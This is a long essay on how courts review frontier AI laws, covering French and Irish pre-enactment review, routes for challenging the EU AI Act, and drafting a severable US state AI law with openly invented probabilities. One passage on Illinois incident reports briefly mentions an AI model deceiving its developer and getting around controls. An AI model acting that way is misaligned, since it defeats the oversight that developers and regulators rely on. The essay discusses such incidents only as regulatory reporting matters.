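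Even specific approval lapses if the law or the facts have changed in a way that affects the provision. In 1993 the Council approved rules on police custody. When suspects challenged the rules in 2010, it agreed to review them again, partly because police had detained people more than 790,000 times in 2009 and the number of officers who could order detention had risen from 25,000 to 53,000. The Council then held the central rules unconstitutional, mainly because suspects did not get effective help from a lawyer. It kept the rules in force until July 2011 so that parliament could replace them.

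### How much certainty is worth

A company that knows an audit duty is permanently valid can hire staff and sign long contracts with auditors, and the regulator can budget without setting money aside for a lawsuit. But the legislature can still change the duty, so even the Irish immunity gives a company less certainty than it seems to. The 1996 review group thought that abolishing the immunity would reduce legal certainty only slightly.

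When a court reviews a bill before it becomes law, a wrongful rejection is easier to repair than a wrongful approval. If the court wrongly rejects a bill, parliament can remove or rewrite the provision at issue and pass the bill again, as Ireland did with its new employment equality law in 1998. If the court wrongly approves a bill and the approval is permanent, a company harmed by the mistake has to persuade a majority of legislators to help it, which a small developer competing with OpenAI or Google may be unable to do.

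Permanent approval makes sense for some provisions. Hogan argues that Article 26 works best when the outcome wouldn't depend on who sued, and when a later ruling against the law would do damage that is hard to undo. The one bill that Higgins referred, on how Ireland appoints its judges, met both conditions, since a later ruling against it could have cast doubt on every judge appointed under it. In a frontier AI law, early and final approval would suit the rules on who may sit on a licensing body, but not a compute threshold, whose justification depends on facts that may change within a couple of years.

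The French rule is better for most of a frontier AI law. A developer cannot reopen a decided point merely because it dislikes the result, but it can do so when a threshold stops working, and the Council can delay the effect of its ruling while parliament replaces the threshold. But almost any company can claim that AI has changed since the last decision. France limits such claims by having its highest ordinary and administrative courts decide within three months whether to send a question to the Council. American courts have no comparable filter, so a state that wins its first case should keep collecting evidence to defend the law against later challenges.

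## Review of the EU AI Act and partial annulment

The European Union's courts review legislation only after the legislature has adopted it, whereas judges in Ireland and France can review a bill before it becomes law. Even after adoption, companies can rarely challenge the EU's AI Act directly and must usually wait until the European Commission, the EU's executive, applies it to them.

### The duties and the Commission's powers

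The AI Act, adopted in 2024, calls the developer of a model its provider. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A provider has further duties if its model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The EU threshold is under review, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*.

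Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the four extra duties. The provider must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. The duty to mitigate risk goes beyond the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which mainly require a developer to follow its own plan, though the Act does not require a licence to release a model.

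The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers of increasing severity. The first is to request documents and information. The second is to evaluate the model itself, which the AI Office can do if the answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through an API (a software connection to the model) or other technical means, "including source code", according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page.

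The third power is to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" from an evaluation before it can request measures to mitigate a risk, but it can request a recall if that is "necessary and appropriate". A developer facing a recall would surely argue that the more drastic measure needs at least as much evidence.

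The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It asked leading developers about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and sent other requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed training-data summaries. A company that ignores a request, gives a misleading answer or obstructs an evaluation risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

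The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added detailed powers over AI *systems* (products built on models) but did not change the duties for models or the powers to evaluate and fine. The AI Office now supervises a chatbot if the same company made both the chatbot and its model, and it can inspect that company's premises. Article 92 gives the Office access to a model but no power to enter a building.

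### Suing the legislature directly

Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets certain applicants ask the EU courts to annul an act. Member states and the main EU institutions can challenge any legislation without showing that it injures them. They have two months to do so, plus about three and a half weeks that the courts' rules add for published acts. The deadline for challenging the AI Act passed in early October 2024.

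The Omnibus started a new period for seeking annulment, which ended in October 2026. The Court of Justice held in 2007 that an amendment also reopens older provisions to challenge if they form a whole with the amended one. A government might have used that rule against parts of the Act, but it would have had trouble challenging the testing duty this way because the Omnibus changed so little about models.

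To seek annulment of legislation, a company has to show that the legislation concerns it directly and individually. In *Plaumann v Commission* (1963), a German importer of clementines challenged a decision that kept the customs duty on them high. The Court dismissed the case because anyone could start importing clementines. OpenAI would have the same difficulty with the AI Act. Very few companies train models above the threshold, which would help with a facial challenge in an American court, but any company with enough money could start training them.

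Since 2009 it has been easier for companies to challenge general rules that are not legislation, such as the Commission's delegated acts, which supplement or adjust a statute. The rule must affect the company directly and apply without further measures. Dassault Aviation, a French aircraft maker, challenged a delegated act that excluded private and business jets from a list of activities counted as helping the climate. In June 2026 the General Court, the EU's lower court, accepted that the exclusion affected Dassault's reporting and financing enough to let it sue, according to Mondaq's *European Court of Justice Rules on Taxonomy Criteria*.

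The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by delegated act. If it lowered the threshold, a developer newly brought under the Act could argue that it should be able to sue at once because its new duties start automatically. Waiting for a fine would be risky, because a company that clearly could have sued in time but did not may lose the chance to raise the same objection later.

### National courts and the plea of illegality

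A national court cannot declare an EU act invalid. If it has serious doubts, it must refer the question to the Court of Justice under Article 267 of the Treaty. Opponents of EU laws have often succeeded this way. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), references from Irish and Austrian courts led the Court to strike down a directive that made telephone companies store records of their customers' calls.

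The duties for AI models will probably produce fewer references, because the Commission enforces them rather than national regulators. A reference could still come from a private dispute, for example if a publisher sued a developer over a poor summary of its training data and the developer argued that the duty to publish a summary was invalid. It is unsettled whether private parties can sue to enforce that duty.

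Article 277 provides another route, the plea of illegality. A company that is already challenging a Commission decision can argue that the general rule on which it is based is unlawful, even if the deadline for challenging that rule has passed. The rule must have a direct legal connection with the decision. If the company wins, the court disregards the rule in that case and annuls the decision, but the rule remains in force.

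| Route | Who can use it | Time limit | Result of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct action against legislation | Member states and EU institutions; companies only rarely | Two months plus extra days | The act, or part of it, is void for everyone |
| Direct action against a delegated act | Also companies it affects directly, if it needs no further measure | The same | The same |
| Reference from a national court | Any party to a national case, if the judge agrees to refer | None, unless the party clearly could have sued directly | The Court declares the act, or part of it, invalid |
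| Action against a Commission decision or fine | The company that received it | Two months from notification, plus ten days | The court annuls the decision or changes the fine |
| Plea of illegality | A party to a direct action | None of its own | The court disregards the general rule in that case |

### A developer fined for refusing an evaluation

Suppose the AI Office asks a developer for its source code and the developer refuses. Before the Commission can fine the developer, it has to send its preliminary findings and let the developer respond. An implementing regulation in force since 10 August 2026 covers these steps and access to the Commission's file, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. If the Commission then imposes a €200 million fine, the developer could challenge it in the General Court, whose judgment could be appealed to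 the Court of Justice on points of law.

A developer challenging an evaluation would start with the request for access. The AI Office must consult a board of national representatives before an evaluation and, unless it is investigating a systemic risk, must show that the information it already had was insufficient. The request must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons, deadline and possible fines. The developer could also argue that access through an API would have answered the Commission's questions without exposing its code.

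The developer could then use a plea of illegality to attack the implementing regulation or Article 92 itself. The law firm CMS reported that the Commission's draft regulation allowed requests for model weights and hosting infrastructure, neither of which Article 92 mentions. If the Commission demanded the weights, the developer could argue that only the legislature can authorise this. The Commission would answer that weights fall within "further appropriate technical means and tools". The developer could not use this case to attack the duty to publish a training-data summary, because the fine was not based on that duty.

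The court has unlimited jurisdiction over the fine, so it can cancel, reduce or increase it. It can therefore accept that the refusal was unlawful and still decide that €200 million is too much.

It is harder to say whether the developer should have sued earlier. An EU act can be challenged if it has binding legal effects, and Article 92 obliges a provider to give the access requested. For AI systems, the Omnibus distinguishes simple requests, which a company may decline, from formal decisions, which must mention the right to go to court. Articles 91 and 92 do not make this distinction for models. If a request counts as a binding decision, it becomes final after two months and ten days, and the developer may be unable to dispute it when it is later fined. A cautious developer that objects to a request should therefore sue straight away.

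Suing does not suspend a decision, but the court's president can suspend it if the company has a reasonable case, faces serious and irreparable harm, and has the stronger interest. Amazon sought to suspend its duty under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, to publish a searchable archive of its advertisements. The General Court's president granted the suspension in 2023, but the Court of Justice's vice-president reversed it in 2024. He accepted that publication could cause Amazon lasting harm, but thought that a delay of several years would do too much damage to the law's purpose. A developer asking to keep its code secret during the case could distinguish this ruling, because the Commission can evaluate a model in other ways.

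### Legal basis and fundamental rights

The EU can legislate only where the treaties give it power. Like the Omnibus, the AI Act rests mainly on Article 114, which allows the EU to harmonise national rules so that its internal market works better. Member states had hardly begun to regulate frontier models in 2024, but the Court lets the legislature prevent obstacles to trade that are likely to appear. A developer usually sells the same model in all 27 countries, so conflicting safety rules would be an obvious obstacle. This argument is less convincing for risks that arise while a model is being developed, before anyone in the EU can use it.

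Most other objections would rely on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 11 protects expression, Article 16 the freedom to conduct a business, and Article 17 property. The Court of Justice also protects business secrets as a general principle of EU law. Under Article 52, a law may limit these rights if it respects their essence and is proportionate to a legitimate aim. The Court applies this one test more or less strictly, whereas an American court first chooses between levels of scrutiny. The Court of Justice usually gives the legislature wide discretion on technical and economic questions.

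The General Court's *Amazon EU v Commission* (2025) is the closest guide. Amazon challenged a decision that classified its shop as a very large platform, and raised a plea of illegality against the threshold of 45 million users. It argued that a shop does not spread the kind of harm that a social network does. The court accepted that the extra duties restricted Amazon's business, but held that the legislature could reasonably find that a shop with so many users posed systemic risks, such as the sale of illegal products. It also rejected Amazon's claims about expression and confidential information. Like a count of users, a compute threshold is a crude measure of risk, so a Charter challenge to it would probably fail too.

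A developer is more likely to succeed in challenging a particular demand under the Act than in challenging the Act itself. Information that the Commission obtains under Article 55 is confidential, which makes the duty to provide it easier to justify. Confidentiality also weakens any speech claim, since the developer is not addressing the public. The training-data summary is public, but it consists largely of facts, which also weakens a speech claim.

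The Omnibus also banned AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The bans have applied since 2 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The preamble states that they respect Articles 11 and 16 and gives reasons, such as an exception for images made with consent. These reasons help the legislature defend the bans in court, but judges decide for themselves whether the bans respect those articles.

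### When the Court can annul part of an act

The EU courts may annul part of an act if that part is severable, meaning that removing it does not alter the substance of the rest. In *France v Parliament and Council* (2005), about a ban on testing cosmetics on animals, the Court called this an objective test that does not depend on the political intention of those who adopted the act. California's courts, by contrast, ask what legislators would have preferred. The AI Act has no severability clause, but such a clause would carry little weight under the EU test.

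Germany won the annulment of an entire directive in the first *Tobacco Advertising* case (2000). The directive banned nearly all tobacco advertising and sponsorship under the internal-market power now in Article 114. The Court accepted that different national rules on newspaper advertisements could obstruct trade in newspapers, so the EU could have banned those advertisements. But banning advertisements on posters, parasols and ashtrays did nothing to help trade. The Court could not save the valid part without rewriting the directive's single general prohibition, so it annulled the whole directive and left the rewriting to the legislature. The legislature adopted a narrower ban in 2003, which Germany also challenged, but it lost that case in 2006.

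In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), the Court refused to consider a request for partial annulment because it covered too little of the article. Article 17 of a 2019 copyright directive makes platforms such as YouTube liable for users' illegal uploads unless they meet several conditions. Poland asked the Court to annul only the conditions that in practice require automatic filters. Without those conditions, platforms could have escaped liability much more easily, which would have changed the balance the article set between platforms and copyright owners. Poland had asked in the alternative for the Court to annul all of Article 17. The Court considered that request but rejected it because the article had enough safeguards for lawful uploads.

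If a government challenged a future amendment to Article 55 of the AI Act, it should plead in the same way. The duties on incident reports and cybersecurity are in separate points and could operate without the others. But striking "mitigate" from the duty to "assess and mitigate" risks would leave providers obliged to study risks without reducing them, and the Court might well call that a change of substance. The government should therefore ask the Court to annul the word, failing that the whole duty, and failing that the article. The whole chapter on general-purpose AI models is probably severable from the rest of the Act, since the Commission's original 2021 proposal covered AI systems without it.

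A company that wins a partial annulment may not get the benefit it wanted. In Dassault's case, the General Court annulled the entire section on aircraft manufacturing, including the criteria that helped makers of commercial airliners. This removed the exclusion of business jets, but the Commission would have to write new criteria before they could qualify.

A court can also hold a provision invalid for only some of those it covers. In *Schecke* (2010), on a reference from a German court, the Court of Justice reviewed EU rules that made governments publish the names of everyone who received farm subsidies, with the amounts. The Court held the rules invalid for individuals but left them in force for companies, although the wording of the rules did not distinguish between the two. They were invalid for individuals because the legislature had not considered less intrusive ways to inform the public.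 A developer could cite *Schecke* to argue that a disclosure duty is invalid for one type of model, if it could describe that type clearly.

### Keeping an annulled act in force

An annulled act is normally void from the start, but Article 264 lets the Court keep some of its effects in place, usually to give an institution time to replace it. The General Court did this in *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025) and in a parallel case that Meta brought.

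The Digital Services Act lets the Commission charge the largest platforms a yearly fee for supervising them. The fee depends partly on how many people use each platform, and the Commission had set out its method for counting users in the decisions that fixed each company's fee. According to eucrim, the court held that such an important part of the calculation belonged in a delegated act, which Parliament and the Council can object to.

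The court annulled the 2023 fee decisions but provisionally maintained their effects, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025) announced. The court gave the Commission up to 12 months from the date the judgments became final to correct the method and issue new decisions. Meta and TikTok therefore won their cases but did not get their money back in the meantime. Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025) reports that the judges found nothing wrong with the duty to pay a fee.

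If a court found that the Commission had put rules on the AI Office's evaluations in the wrong kind of act, it could keep them in force for a year so that supervision did not stop. It would have less reason to do so if the evaluations themselves violated the Charter. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the Court of Justice declared the Data Retention Directive invalid without any transition, although its Advocate General had recommended one. But the Court has no fixed rule against a delay in rights cases. In *Kadi* (2008), it found that the EU had frozen a Saudi businessman's assets without a fair hearing. It still kept the freeze in place for up to three months so that he could not move the money before the EU corrected its procedure.

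### The code of practice and pending cases

By early December 2026, no publicly reported case had challenged the Act's duties for models, the code of practice or an AI Office request. A Bulgarian court referred questions about the Act in 2024, in a dispute over a telephone company's automated billing, but they concerned the Act's meaning, not its validity.

The voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet their duties. Meta refused to sign it in 2025. A developer that does not follow the code must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", so it might argue that the code is binding in practice. The Omnibus makes that argument harder to make because it removed the Commission's power to give the code general legal force, and its preamble describes such codes as having "limited legal effect".

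The Court of Justice hears direct challenges only to binding acts. In 2018 it refused to hear Belgium's challenge to a Commission recommendation on online gambling because the recommendation was not binding. Three years later, however, it reviewed non-binding guidelines for banks after a French court referred the question, although a bank could not have challenged them directly. A developer that wants a ruling on the AI Act's code of practice could try to get a national court to refer the question. It could also ignore the code and challenge any Commission decision that treats ignoring it as a breach.

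## Drafting a frontier AI law to survive partial invalidation: a worked example

An American state legislature has more influence than the EU legislature over which parts of a law survive a lawsuit, because American courts give some weight to severability clauses and to what legislators wanted. Suppose a state is writing a frontier AI law from scratch, expects developers to sue, and thinks a court will probably strike down at least one provision.

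### A model law with five duties

The model law takes its parts from Illinois. It requires every large frontier developer to:

1. publish a safety framework and follow it;
2. report critical safety incidents to the state;
3. assess each new model for catastrophic risk before release;
4. hire an independent auditor each year to check its conduct against the published framework;
5. protect employees who warn about dangers or violations.

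Only the audit depends on another duty, since without the framework the auditor would have nothing to compare the company's conduct with. The risk assessment can stand alone because the model law lists the dangers to test for. Under the text the Illinois General Assembly passed, developers instead summarise the assessments they make under their own frameworks, so there the risk assessment duty depends on the framework too. Whistleblower protection would still cover warnings about danger if the other duties fell. All five duties use the same definition of "catastrophic risk".

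### The arithmetic

The probabilities here are invented, because there are no rulings on frontier AI laws from which to estimate real ones. Suppose each duty has a 15% chance of being struck down, regardless of what happens to the others.

If the law is inseverable, it survives only if all five duties do, and the chance of that is 0.85^5, or 44%. If it is severable, each duty has an 85% chance of surviving, except the audit duty, which also depends on the framework duty surviving and so has a 72% chance (0.85 × 0.85). On average, the severable law keeps 82% of its duties.

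If there is also a 10% chance that a court finds the shared definition too vague and every duty falls with it, each figure must be multiplied by 0.9.

| | Without the risk to the definition | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole law, if inseverable | 44% | 40% |
| Each duty except the audit, if severable | 85% | 77% |
| Audit, if severable | 72% | 65% |
| Average share of duties kept, if severable | 82% | 74% |

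The shared definition raises the chance that a severable law loses all five duties from about one in 2,000 to one in ten. This is its worst effect, and the averages do not show it.

Assuming that the duties stand or fall independently overstates the benefit of severability. A ruling that the state cannot compel opinions about catastrophic risk would threaten both the framework and the risk assessment. If all five duties always stood or fell together, an inseverable law would also survive 85% of the time, before counting the risk to the definition, and a severability clause would add nothing. Real duties are somewhere between fully independent and fully linked. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection have little in common legally with publishing a framework, so severability probably helps them most.

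### Keeping duties and definitions apart

A self-contained duty has its own trigger, deadline and penalty. California's whistleblower protection comes close. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows that the legislature put it in the Labor Code and the framework rules in the Business and Professions Code. Employees can also sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, so the protection would work even if a court struck down the Attorney General's fines. Illinois, by contrast, put the framework, the transparency reports and the audit in one section, and used a single sentence to list the main fines for breaking them.

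Separating provisions makes a law longer, and lawyers can dispute small differences between similar sections. It can also force the legislature to make a decision it wanted to avoid. An audit that does not rely on the company's framework needs another standard, and legislators may be unable to agree on one. A simpler solution is to have the auditor check the framework the company maintains, whether or not the company has published it. The audit would then survive a ruling that struck down only the publication requirement.

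Defining terms separately for each duty mainly guards against losing every duty at once. Suppose the model law defined a reportable incident by events such as a death or a theft of model weights, and protected employees who warn of any serious danger to public safety. The reporting and whistleblower duties would then no longer depend on the term "catastrophic risk". On the invented figures, this raises the average share of duties that survive only from 74% to 78%, but it cuts the chance of losing all five from 10% to about 0.3%.

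The drawback is that companies must apply several tests instead of one, and perhaps different tests in different states. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three existing laws, which share their definition of catastrophic risk, together amount to a national compliance standard. A fourth state that copied the definition would make compliance easier and could better answer claims about interstate commerce. But if a court in one state found the definition too vague, developers would cite the ruling in all the others. A reasonable compromise is to copy the definition for the framework, where a common text saves companies the most work, and keep it out of incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

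### Publication, wording and evidence

Filing a document confidentially instead of publishing it weakens a speech claim, though the ruling on children's risk assessments shows that it does not remove the claim. Confidential filing also protects trade secrets without a dispute over every redaction. The public loses the most, because customers cannot compare developers and outside researchers cannot point out a weak test. The state can make up for some of this loss by publishing its own account, which is government speech and compels nobody else to speak. From 2029, the Illinois agency must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, but only in anonymous and aggregated form, so a hospital could not use the report to choose which model to buy.

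The model law could instead divide the framework, so that developers publish the facts and send their judgments to the state. After *Sanchez*, a duty to state which tests a company runs is much safer than a duty to predict a disaster. Judgments can easily get into a factual document, as they do in Illinois's incident reports, which must give the date, a short description and "the reasons the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident". If an AI model has deceived its developer, those reasons must include why the deception shows an increased catastrophic risk. The model law could require the developer to report only what the AI did and which controls it got around, and let the agency classify the incident.

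Factual wording also has drawbacks. A company could publish every test score without revealing whether its own staff find the scores alarming, which may be what the public most needs to know. If the statute lists the tests, the list will soon be out of date.

A legislature also needs evidence that each duty works, which California lacked for its rule on suppliers' emissions in *Sanchez*. For AI, publication is itself supposed to produce that evidence. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes California's strategy as starting with transparency and building the evidence base for later regulation. A court applying strict scrutiny, however, may want the evidence first. The state could begin with confidential filing, study what companies submit for two years, and then decide whether it can justify publication. This is slower and leaves the public uninformed in the meantime.

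A statute's findings can also hurt the state. In *Fresenius Med. Care Orange County, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), the Ninth Circuit invalidated several rules in a California law meant to stop dialysis companies from profiting when charities they fund help patients pay for private insurance. The court then used the law's own statement of purpose to decide that a valid disclosure rule would not serve that purpose on its own, and struck that rule down too. If the model law's findings mention only transparency, a challenger will argue that the other duties should fall if the publication duty does. The findings should therefore give each duty its own purpose, such as emergency response for incident reports.

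Good legislative findings take time to write, and Illinois moved quickly on SB 315. According to LegiScan, the Senate adopted four floor amendments and passed the bill on the same day, 21 May 2026, and both houses had completed action on it eight days later. But the House vote was 110 to 0, which makes it hard to argue that the bill needed any single duty to get enough votes.

### Clauses, fallbacks and scheduled review

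A severability clause covering both provisions and applications is easy to add. The dialysis law had none, so the Ninth Circuit applied California's three tests directly and admitted that its answer was partly speculation. A clause would have given the state a presumption in its favour. However, a general clause may preserve a combination of rules that no legislator would have supported. The model law should therefore add a narrow inseverability clause wherever legislators accept one provision in exchange for another.

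Fallback duties offer more protection than a severability clause alone. Suppose a court that strikes down the publication duty would still accept a confidential framework two times out of three. A framework duty would then survive in one form or the other 95% of the time, leaving aside the risk to the definition, and an audit that could use either version would survive 81% of the time instead of 72%. Gorod (2013) argues in *The Collateral Consequences of Ex Post Judicial Review* that judicial review disrupts democratic preferences more than the Constitution requires, because nothing automatically replaces a law that a court strikes down. A fallback supplies that replacement in advance. But the legislature has to write it without knowing why the first version will fail, and the court's reason may apply to the fallback too.

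A fallback should not be designed to threaten judges. Dorf (2015), in *Coercing the Judiciary, Hypothetically and Kansas-Style*, distinguishes substitutes, which preserve as much of a law as possible, from threats meant to frighten judges into upholding it. His example of a threat is a Kansas law that would have ended funding for the state's courts if they invalidated a provision reorganising them. Dorf thinks such threats are unconstitutional because a judge who fears losing funding is not impartial. Fish disagrees, and thinks politics will usually prevent them anyway. Confidential filing is clearly a substitute. A fallback that banned every new model if a court struck down the publication duty would look much more like a threat and would probably be an invalid restraint on its own.

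Scheduled review addresses gradual growth in the number of models the law covers. Only a handful exceed the threshold of 10^26 operations today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The threshold may therefore cover ordinary models by 2030. The Illinois agency must include any recommended changes to the act in its yearly report, but legislators can ignore them. A sunset clause, under which the law expires unless legislators renew it, would force a decision, but it would also let a later legislature end all five duties by doing nothing. The model law could instead let the agency adjust the threshold within a range fixed by statute, though a developer might then challenge the delegation.

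### When severance works in law but fails in policy

A court can apply every severability test correctly and still leave a bad law. California's children's act kept its penalties but lost the period in which companies could correct a violation, because the text tied that period to an invalid duty. The model law would repeat the mistake if it gave developers 60 days to correct a violation only when their last audit was satisfactory. If a court struck down the audit requirement, developers would lose the 60 days but still face the fines. The correction period should be in the section on fines and should not mention audits.

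An audit requirement can also survive without the standard it was meant to check. Suppose a court struck down Illinois's whole framework duty but kept the audit, reasoning that the auditor could still check compliance with the rest of the section. The auditor would verify a model's release date and the languages it supports, then assess the company's internal controls with no safety plan to test them against. The developer would pay for a full audit every year, and the public might take the report as evidence that the model was safe.

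A court might instead strike only the phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" as too vague. Each auditor would then choose its own method, and each developer would choose its auditor. Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, said that specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do these audits, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Even if he is right, their ability to do the audits would not give them a shared standard.

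A surviving rule may work against the law's purpose. If courts struck down the publication duties in the California and Illinois laws but kept the bans on misleading statements, a company could be fined for describing its safety work inaccurately but not for staying silent. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith reduces this problem, but a cautious lawyer would still advise saying less.

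Cross-references also cause trouble. Illinois lets a developer comply by following an equivalent federal rule, but only if that rule requires audits at least as strict as the state's. If a court struck down the state audit requirement but left this condition in place, it would be unclear what standard the federal audits had to meet.

The Ninth Circuit avoided such an outcome in the dialysis case. The valid rule required charities to tell patients about all their insurance options, but the ban on steering patients toward private insurance had already been struck down. About 90% of the companies' patients had public insurance, so if the information changed anyone's mind, it would mostly move people to the private plans that worried the legislature. The court therefore refused to keep the rule. A state cannot count on judges to notice every such problem, especially when a severability clause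 encourages them to save what they can. A law with five duties can be reduced to 30 different partial laws, few enough for a drafting office to read each one and ask whether legislators would vote for it.

### Careless drafting and democratic choice

Critics of severability can argue that it makes legislators careless. In an inseverable law, every legally doubtful duty puts the others at risk. On the invented figures, four duties have a 52% chance of all surviving, and adding a fifth that is as likely as not to be struck down cuts the chance that the law survives to 26%. A sensible drafter would leave it out. In a severable law, the fifth duty doesn't put the other four at risk, so legislators can take credit for it and let a court remove it.

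Gaynor, in *Unsafe Defaults in Statutory Severability Analysis*, makes a different argument against severance as the default. If a court wrongly strikes down a whole statute, Congress can pass it again by an ordinary vote, with a severability clause. But if the court severs a limit on the executive and leaves the power in force, the President can veto any attempt to restore the limit, and Congress can override the veto only with a two-thirds majority in each house.

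On the other side, Gans (2019), in *To Save and Not To Destroy*, treats saving the valid parts of a law as a basic rule of judicial restraint. Legislators voted for those parts, and nobody has shown that they violate the Constitution. Under an inseverable version of the model law, an engineer could lose protection against dismissal because the legislature had described an auditor's qualifications badly. That seems a serious harm to accept for the sake of teaching legislators to draft more carefully. Careless drafting still costs the state money under a severable law, since the state must pay for the lawsuit and may have to pay the winning developer's legal fees.

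Gaynor's point still holds for provisions that limit officials. In most states, a governor who likes an unlimited power can veto a bill to restore its limits, just as a President can. The model law should therefore make the companies' duties severable from one another, but each official power inseverable from its main safeguard. For example, if a court struck down the developer's right to a hearing over an auditor's demands, the fine for refusing those demands should fall too.

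### Losses without a judgment

The percentages count only final rulings, but a duty can be out of force for years before a final ruling. Governor Newsom signed California's climate-risk law, SB 261, in October 2023, and three years later no court had ruled on its merits, according to The Dispute Index. In *United States of America Chamber of Commerce v. Randolph* (2025), the Ninth Circuit suspended the law during the appeal with a two-sentence order. WilmerHale's *California's Climate Disclosure Laws* (2025) notes that the order gave no reasons and came about six weeks before the first reports were due.

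Deadlines can be delayed even for duties that no court has blocked. California's regulator moved the first deadline for emissions reports under SB 253 from 30 June to 10 August 2026, according to Dechert's *Enforcement Of California Climate Disclosure Law Paused* (2025), and companies eventually had until 10 November. The lawsuit may be unrelated to the delays, since regulators often need more time to write rules.

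A second invented example shows how much an early suspension can reduce a provision's time in force. Suppose a final ruling comes after three years, and the publication duty has an 85% chance of surviving it. If the duty stays in force during the case, it will operate for an average of about nine of its first ten years. If a court suspends it until the ruling, the average is about six. Better drafting might raise the chance of survival to 95%, but this would add only about eight months to that six-year average, whereas avoiding the suspension would add three years. The state should therefore have its evidence and severability arguments ready for the first hearing, when it may have only weeks to respond.

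A state may give up a duty sooner for financial or political reasons. California agreed in a settlement to stop enforcing its content-moderation reporting requirement, and Colorado repealed its discrimination law before any judge had ruled on it. Under *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), a state that repeals a challenged law usually doesn't have to pay the challenger's legal fees, even after a preliminary injunction. Severability helps in negotiations because the Attorney General can give up one duty and keep the other four. But officials may bargain away a duty that legislators cared about, without a vote. The model law could require the Attorney General to publish any such settlement and explain it to the legislature. This would make it harder to give up a duty unnoticed, while leaving the state's lawyers in control of the lawsuit.

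Fixed dates are a smaller problem and easy to avoid. The dialysis law gave affected parties until 1 July 2020 to ask a federal agency for an opinion that could have delayed the law's effect on them. A trial judge blocked the law before that date, nobody asked, and in 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that it could do nothing about the missed deadline. A developer that won an early injunction against the model law could lose a correction period or an exemption in the same way. The law should count such periods from the day a duty becomes enforceable and add back any time that a court suspends the duty.
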